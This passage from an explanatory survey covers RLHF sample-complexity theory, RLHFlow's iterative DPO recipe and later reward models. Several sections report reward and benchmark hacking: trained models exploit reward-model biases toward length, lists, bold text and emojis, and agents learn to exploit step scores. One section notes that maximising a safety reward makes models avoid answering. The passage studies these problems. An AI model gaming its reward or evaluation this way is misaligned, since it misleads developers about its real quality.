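The team compared these methods on a 3-billion-parameter model, Open-LLaMA-3B-V2, using prompts from HH-RLHF. They used a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM-13B, in place of human labellers and called its scores the "gold" reward. DPO and both versions of RSO had 77,000 labelled pairs from the start. The hybrid method started with 25,000 pairs and obtained the other 52,000 during training, for the same total. The last column shows GPT-4's judgments on 100 HH-RLHF prompts.

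| Method | Gold reward | Gold reward on unfamiliar prompts | Wins, losses and ties against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.27 | −0.21 | not reported |
| DPO | 2.15 | 1.71 | – |
| RSO | 2.25 | 1.89 | 36, 30, 34 |
| Multi-step RSO | 2.59 | 2.41 | 37, 24, 39 |
| Hybrid | 2.67 | 2.46 | 42, 13, 45 |

The hybrid method did best, but multi-step RSO achieved most of that gain over DPO without any new gold labels. This suggests training on the improved model's own responses matters more than having the gold model label them. GPT-4's preference for the hybrid method over DPO is clear on these prompts, but the other two differences could be due to chance. On the unfamiliar prompts, one table in the paper gives the hybrid method a GPT-4 score of 0.59, but the wins and ties in another table give a score of 0.52.

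UltraRM supplied both the gold reward and the training labels. The experiment therefore shows which method best learns to match UltraRM's scores, and people might rate the responses differently, possibly because of their length. The hybrid model's responses grew from an average of 161 tokens after the first round to 263 after the third. DPO's responses averaged 241 tokens and multi-step RSO's averaged 240, so length can't explain the gap between those two methods. In a larger test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the online method won 30.49% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons with GPT-4, or 24.17% after a correction for length.

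The 3-billion-parameter test also leaves the enhancer untested, because the second response always came from the initial model.

### From 1/ε² to 1/ε

Under Theorem 3, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that it need only take twice as many once ε is small. Their bound grows as 1/(ηε). (This paper and the two that followed it write η for the inverse of the penalty weight. The formulas here convert their results, so a larger η still means a stronger penalty.)

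The gain comes from J being flat at its peak, so small reward errors lower it very little. In the Paris example at η = 1, the true reward gap is 1. If the fitted gap is 1.2, the policy answers Paris 77% of the time instead of 73%, and J falls by 0.0037. If the fitted gap is 1.4, J falls by 0.0137, nearly four times as much for twice the error. In general, J falls by at most about the squared reward error divided by η, and with n samples the squared error shrinks as 1/n. Earlier proofs bounded the fall by the error itself, which shrinks only as 1/√n.

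If we ignore constants and coverage, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 give about 1,000 samples instead of 10,000. At ε = 0.1 both formulas give 100, so the gain appears only when ε is smaller than η. The team also proved that, for ε below 1/256 and η below 1/4, no algorithm can improve on this dependence on ε.

The first stage of their algorithm samples from the reference policy until the fitted reward is accurate to within about η for every response. The policy built from that reward is then close enough to π* to supply the second stage's samples, and a final fit uses all the data. The first stage takes about D²/η² samples, where D² measures how badly the reference policy's responses can miss a disagreement between two candidate reward functions. With D² = 10 and η = 0.1, the first stage takes about 1,000 samples. The new bound adds this term to the second stage's sample count, whereas earlier bounds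 multiplied the two. But the new bound requires the reference policy to cover all responses reasonably well, which is a strong condition.

With preference labels instead of numerical scores, both stages also grow by a factor of e^B, where B is now the largest possible reward. This factor is about 148 at B = 5 and grows exponentially with B, though more slowly than 1/γ². The paper attributes it to the shape of the sigmoid and describes it as common in RLHF theory.

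### Optimism online

In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) dropped the coverage condition. Their algorithm reverses pessimism by adding the uncertainty to the fitted reward, then uses the best policy for the total. Overestimates are useful online because the policy tries the overrated responses and the new data correct the mistake.

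The paper measures regret, the sum of the shortfalls in J over T rounds. Earlier bounds on regret grew as √T, while this paper's bound grows as (1/η) ln T, times the complexity of the reward class. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies √T by 10 and ln T by 1.5. The proof again replaces errors with squared errors. Because the estimates are always too high, each round's shortfall is at most the average squared error on the current policy's responses, divided by η. The algorithm collects data on those same responses, so the errors cannot stay large for long.

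The proof covers numerical rewards, such as a checker's verdict on a mathematics answer. The authors say that existing techniques would extend it to preference pairs. They also prove a logarithmic bound for tasks with several steps, though this bound also grows with the number of steps.

They suggest that their result fits the efficiency of RLHF in practice, where tens of thousands of samples, far fewer than traditional deep reinforcement learning needs, can greatly improve a large model. This efficiency is weak evidence for the role of the penalty, because RLHF also starts from a model that already writes well.

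The same paper traces a related use of optimism to Zhang's *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2022). Ordinary Thompson sampling picks a reward function at random, favouring those that fit the data, and acts as if it were true. Zhang's version gives extra weight to functions whose maximum reward is high, which encourages exploration. Several methods from 2024, including XPO by Xie and colleagues, use this kind of bias in preference learning.

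The formula for π* shows how DPO can favour reward functions under which the best achievable J is high. Only reward differences matter, so one can set the reference policy's average reward to zero. The best achievable J is then η KL(π₀ ‖ π*). Favouring a high J therefore means adding a term to the DPO loss that makes the reference policy's usual responses less likely. This pushes the model to try other responses without the explicit uncertainty computation that the enhancer requires.

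### Offline data and other penalties

Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) showed in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* that pessimism also achieves the 1/ε rate on a fixed dataset. The data need to cover only π*, but poor coverage now multiplies the number of samples required, and they proved that this is unavoidable. One measure of coverage is the largest ratio of π* to π₀. With rewards between 0 and 1, this ratio can reach e^(1/η), or about 22,000 at η = 0.1.

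Some other penalties remove the need for a coverage condition. One is the χ² divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability much more than KL does. With it, the 1/ε rate requires neither pessimism nor coverage.

That result is less useful than it sounds, because the best policy under a χ² penalty can stay very close to the reference policy. Suppose the only good response has reward 1, everything else has reward 0, and the reference policy gives the good response once in 1,000 tries. At η = 0.1, the best policy gives it 96% of the time under a KL penalty but 1.1% of the time under a χ² penalty. Lowering η to about 0.001 raises the χ² figure to 96% but also makes the bound on the number of samples about 100 times larger. The team checked its rates on simulated bandits and a dataset of handwritten digits, but not on language models.

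### What the guarantees leave out

The main objection to all these results is that their faster rates come from an easier goal, maximising J rather than the reward alone. At η = 1, the ideal policy in the Paris example gives the worse answer 27% of the time, yet its shortfall in J is zero. A developer who wants nearly the highest possible reward has to reduce η along with ε, and 1/(ηε) then becomes 1/ε² again. As *Towards a Sharp Analysis* acknowledges, maximising the reward alone takes at least that many samples.

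Xiong and colleagues would reply that the penalised goal is closer to what developers want. They point out that a model that maximises a "safety reward" tends to avoid answering at all, and that errors in a learned reward make this problem worse. This is a good argument for having a penalty, but it doesn't establish how large the penalty should be, and the theorems take its coefficient, η, as given.

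The theory also assumes that a true reward exists and that labellers' choices follow it. If labellers favour copied sentences, as they did in OpenAI's 2019 summarisation experiments, a better algorithm will only learn to copy sentences faster.

Sometimes no reward function fits the labellers' preferences. Suppose three equal groups of labellers rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two thirds of the labellers prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

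Ye and colleagues addressed this case in their 2024 work on general preferences by treating alignment as a game between two policies. Each policy tries to produce the response that labellers prefer, and the solution is a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. In the example, if the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, both policies keep doing so, since favouring any one response would let the other side exploit it. The guarantee is weaker, however. According to *Logarithmic Regret*, which Ye and Zhang also co-wrote, the analysis of the game discarded the KL term and got results similar to those for problems without a penalty.

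## The open recipe for iterative preference training and its reward models, 2024 to 2026

In May 2024, *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) developed the iterative DPO of the theory papers into a full training recipe. The team trained Meta's open pretrained model LLaMA-3-8B into a chatbot and described each stage in enough detail for others to repeat it. Meta and Anthropic had already trained chat models in repeated rounds of feedback, but outsiders lacked full access to their data, models and training details.

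Zhang's group at Illinois worked on the project with Salesforce AI Research. The team released its code, preference data and prompts under the name RLHFlow, along with two models of human preference and an 8-billion-parameter chat model, *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*. On the chat model's card, they describe it as an unofficial checkpoint for research and mention a licence issue that was delaying the full release.

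### Two models of preference

The recipe begins with SFT, one pass over public instruction data that includes mathematics and code. It then needs a substitute for human labellers, whom most open projects can't afford. Dong and colleagues gathered ten public preference datasets containing about 849,000 pairs. People labelled roughly a third of these pairs, and OpenAI's GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labelled the rest.

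The team trained two models on the data. One is a Bradley-Terry reward model, which scores one response at a time. The other is a pairwise preference model, which reads the prompt and both responses and answers "A" or "B". It is an ordinary language model fine-tuned to write the right letter, with the order of the responses shuffled so that it doesn't learn to favour one position. If it gives the two letters probabilities p_A and p_B, its estimate of the chance that people prefer A is

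p_A / (p_A + p_B)

A pairwise model does not derive this estimate from a single score for each response, so it can represent circular preferences. The three groups of labellers described earlier had such preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model could not represent.

RewardBench, a public benchmark, measures how often a model picks the better of two responses:

| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
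|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, prompted to judge | 93.6 | 44.3 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Pairwise preference model | 98.3 | 65.8 | 89.7 | 94.7 |

The pairwise model is clearly better only at reasoning, which here means mathematics and code. The team still used the Bradley-Terry model for the main training. It ranks eight responses with eight scores, whereas comparing every pair takes 28 judgements. A length penalty is also easier to subtract from a score, and early runs had shown that length would be a problem.

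RLHFlow advertises the recipe as using only open-source data, but both preference models started from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already preference-trained on data it has not published. It was the only checkpoint the team had early in the project.

### Three rounds of DPO

The team split 60,000 prompts into three batches of 20,000, one for each round. The current model generated several responses to each prompt, some at a sampling temperature of 1.0 and some at 0.7, which makes the output more predictable. The reward model scored the responses, and the best and worst formed a preference pair unless they were identical. The team then trained the model on these pairs using DPO for two epochs with η = 0.1.

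With the four responses about the capital of France, this would pair "The capital is Paris." with "The capital is Lyon." RAFT would have trained only on the first.

Each round continues from the previous round's model, which halved the training time compared with restarting and caused no visible loss of quality. The reference policy in the DPO loss remains the original SFT model.

The paper gives the number of responses per prompt as 8 in one place and 16 in another. Eight responses at each temperature would explain both figures. The worked example in the code repository, RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* (2024), generates four, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

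### In what sense the training is online

Dong and colleagues call their method online iterative RLHF. In the theory, online training means that labellers judge each new batch of responses, which provides new information about the true reward. The recipe instead labels new responses with a reward model that the team trained before the first round and never updated, so the labels add no new information about what people want.

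In their 2023 theory paper, Xiong and colleagues described online learning as interaction with humans and covered "Offline Learning with Pseudo-Labeling" in a separate section. By that standard, the recipe is offline learning with pseudo-labels. It is online only in the weaker sense that the current model generates the responses.

The reward model is kept fixed mainly because of cost. Dong and colleagues also conjecture that a reward model usually generalises better than a policy, which is close to Zhang's argument that judging is easier than generating. They point to an earlier open model that reached 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2 with labels from a preference model of only 0.4 billion parameters. The 2023 experiments also fit this conjecture, since multi-step rejection sampling achieved most of the hybrid method's gain without new gold labels. But nobody corrects the reward model's mistakes between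 rounds, so each round trains the policy further towards them.

The recipe also departs from the theorem because the theorem's enhancer requires an uncertainty estimate that nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. Dong and colleagues keep what they take to be the main insight, which is to make the two policies differ as much as possible while keeping the KL divergence between them moderate. They treat the best and worst responses as samples from two such policies, and argue that the theorem's guarantee still applies.

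That argument is hard to accept, because a wide gap in scores is different from uncertainty. The reward model is already confident that Paris beats Lyon, so it would learn almost nothing from a labeller's judgement on that pair. It might learn a lot from a judgement on two responses it can't separate.

The divergence between the best-of-8 and worst-of-8 policies isn't moderate either. It can reach (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)), or about 18 for n = 8, while a best-of-n policy stays within ln n − (n − 1)/n of the model it samples from, or about 1.2. With a fixed labeller, exploration would reveal little anyway. The pairing makes more sense as a way to give DPO clear contrasts to learn from.

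### Results and the missing comparison

AlpacaEval 2 uses GPT-4 to judge a model's answers to 805 prompts against those of a November 2023 version of GPT-4, and its length-controlled score corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard uses 500 harder prompts and had no length correction. The other tests in the table have fixed answers or automatic checks.

| Test | SFT | One-pass DPO | Iterative DPO | Meta's LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct |
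|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 | 22.9 |
| Arena-Hard | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 20.6 |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 79.6 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.0 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 | 61.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 43.9 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 | 59.5 |

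The model beat Meta's chat version of LLaMA-3-8B on both chat benchmarks, a strong result in 2024 for a university group and a partner using public preference data.

Iteration may account for only part of the 8.8-point gain from 22.5 to 31.3, because the two runs also differed in their data and training length. The one-pass baseline trained for one epoch on Nectar, a public dataset of responses from other models. The iterative model trained for two epochs per round on its own responses to other prompts, labeled by the team's reward model. A cleaner baseline would use the same prompts, reward model and amount of training as the iterative model, but draw every response from the SFT model.

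The choice of reward model also had a large effect. In another experiment, the team replaced theirs with UltraRM-13B, the reward model from the 2023 experiments, and iterative training reached only 20.7 on AlpacaEval 2, below the one-pass baseline. The change lowered the score by 10.6 points, more than the gap between one-pass and iterative DPO.

RLHFlow later released a second version of the chat model with scores for each round. TruthfulQA rose from 59.6 to 63.3 to 64.7 over the three rounds, and HumanEval from 63.4 to 67.1 to 68.3. These scores are better evidence that the later rounds help, although each round also added new prompts. The gains from SFT and DPO differed by benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, better SFT data raised the score from 30 to 41.1, and three rounds of DPO added another 3.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the new SFT data made almost no difference (12.5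 to 12.7), and DPO then raised the score to 31.3.

The first version's small losses on code are an example of the alignment tax, the damage preference training can do to a model's other abilities. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), which Zhang co-wrote, reduces this damage by averaging the model's weights from before and after RLHF. The paper's theoretical explanation is that similar tasks use features in a shared space, so the averaged model can draw on more varied features.

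### Long answers, lists and benchmark hacking

For responses to the same prompt, the correlation between length and reward averaged 0.19 with UltraRM-13B and 0.06 with the team's own reward model. Even the weaker bias matters when every round picks the highest- and lowest-reward responses from a set and trains the model towards the highest. In the second release, the average AlpacaEval answer grew from 1,175 tokens after SFT to 2,157 after the third round, according to the repository.

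Dong and colleagues tested a simple remedy, which was to rank responses by a penalised score:

r(x, a) − 0.001 · (number of characters in a)

A response that is 1,000 characters longer than another now needs one extra point of reward to rank equally with it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead corresponds to a predicted 73% of labellers preferring the longer response.

| Iterative DPO with | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Mean length |
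|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 |
| Own reward model and length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 |

The length penalty raised one chat score by 6.8 points and lowered the other, Arena-Hard, by 7. Dong and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard rewards length. The UltraRM model's results support this, because it beat the concise model on Arena-Hard but did worse on five of the six academic tests. But shorter answers may also leave out things that matter on harder prompts, and these scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

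The team said on the model card that the downloadable chat model was closer to the concise version, but RLHFlow later measured its AlpacaEval 2 score at 30.9, much nearer to the score of the version without the penalty.

Dong and colleagues warn about benchmark hacking, where a model's scores improve more than its responses do. One of their examples shows how this could happen. A model trained with offline RLHF answers "What is Gremolata?" by describing the Italian garnish in one paragraph. The iterative model gives a numbered list of ingredients, then optional additions, proportions and serving advice. The team says that this kind of detail and formatting was a key factor in the higher win rates. Some readers would find the second answer more useful, but a judge biased toward lists would prefer it whether or not it was more useful.

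*From Lists to Emojis* (2024), another paper from Zhang's group and its collaborators, found strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in GPT-4, leading reward models and human evaluators. Because human evaluators shared these biases, human labels alone would not have solved the problem. Adding less than 1% of biased data was enough to bias a reward model significantly. Both best-of-n sampling and online iterative DPO then exploited this bias, since changing a response's format is easier than improving its content.

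### Better judges

ArmoRM, the group's next reward model, gives a response 19 scores instead of one, for qualities such as honesty, safety and verbosity. A small gating network weights each score according to the prompt. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), Wang, Xiong and colleagues built ArmoRM on the Bradley-Terry model from the recipe. They froze that model and trained one new layer to predict the 19 scores, which took so little computation that a CPU was enough.

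ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 85.7 for the pairwise model and 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model in the *RLHF Reward Modeling* repository. Most of ArmoRM's gain over the Bradley-Terry model came in Chat Hard (65.1 to 76.8) and reasoning (86.4 to 97.3), while its score for ordinary chat was slightly lower.

It had soon lost the lead. By 1 October 2024 a 70-billion-parameter model from *HelpSteer2-Preference* topped the leaderboard with 94.1, and in January 2025 RLHFlow reached 95.4 with a 27-billion-parameter model that uses a decision tree. Scores this high left little room to distinguish between good reward models on RewardBench.

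RM-R1 instead reasons in writing before it judges, first setting out the criteria that a good response should meet and then evaluating the candidates against them. *RM-R1* (2025), also co-authored by Zhang, reports an average of 83.9 on RM-Bench for the best 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 70.1 for the best model that outputs only a score.

That lead seems to come from combining reasoning with size. A 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 70.2 or 72.4 depending on the model it started from, hardly better than the 8-billion-parameter scorer at 70.1. A 340-billion-parameter scorer without reasoning reached only 69.5.

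The most relevant result for the recipe is on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the worse response has the more elaborate style. The 8-billion-parameter scorer picked the better response 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the best RM-R1 model picked it 76.7% of the time. Lists and bold text should therefore mislead RM-R1 less often, but it has to write out its reasoning for every judgement, which takes a lot of compute in a loop that ranks many responses to each of 60,000 prompts.

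None of these judges allows for two people who want different things from the same prompt. *MiCRo* (2025), the personalised method that won the EMNLP award, fits a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models to ordinary comparisons. A router then weights the models using a description of what the user wants. If labellers are split between short and long answers, one model can learn to prefer short answers and another long ones. Training the router took only 50 examples with such descriptions per attribute, and the method predicted preferences correctly 82.2% of the time on average on a test of personalised preferences. But the dataset states which criterion the user cares about. Real users often don't, and inferring it from their behaviour would be harder.

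### Use in 2026

The recipe's code is no longer under active development. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* listing dates the last change to 28 December 2024. The repository had 544 stars by June 2026. Other projects have adopted the method. For instance, the training framework OpenRLHF supports iterative DPO and refers users to RLHFlow's code, according to an Ecosyste.ms listing.

RLHFlow itself applied the iterative training loop to mathematics. SourcePulse's *Online-DPO-R1 by RLHFlow* describes a version that still pairs the best response with the worst but takes its rewards from fixed rules instead of a learned reward model, which avoids most of the problems with length and formatting. This also makes iterative DPO an alternative to GRPO, which outperformed it in the 2025 comparison on mathematics.

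The reward models have lasted better than the chat model. RLHFlow's collection on Hugging Face shows about 6,590 downloads for the Bradley-Terry model and 72 for the more accurate pairwise model. Researchers still use ArmoRM, partly because its separate scores are convenient for experiments. For example, *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small Llama model on mixtures of ArmoRM's scores and tested it on qualities left out of training.

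*reward-lens* (2026) examines the inner workings of two reward models, ArmoRM and a single-score model from Skywork. The researchers measured how far through each network a preference between two responses reaches half its final strength. In the Skywork model, this happened about 90% of the way through for every kind of comparison. In ArmoRM, it happened earlier and varied much more from pair to pair, which the researchers attribute to ArmoRM's many scores and its gating network.

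*Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) cites RM-R1 as an example of a judge that derives its own criteria, and argues that comparable judges for AI agents remain underexplored. Existing judges for agents mostly give each step a score without explaining what went wrong, and an agent can learn to exploit that score.
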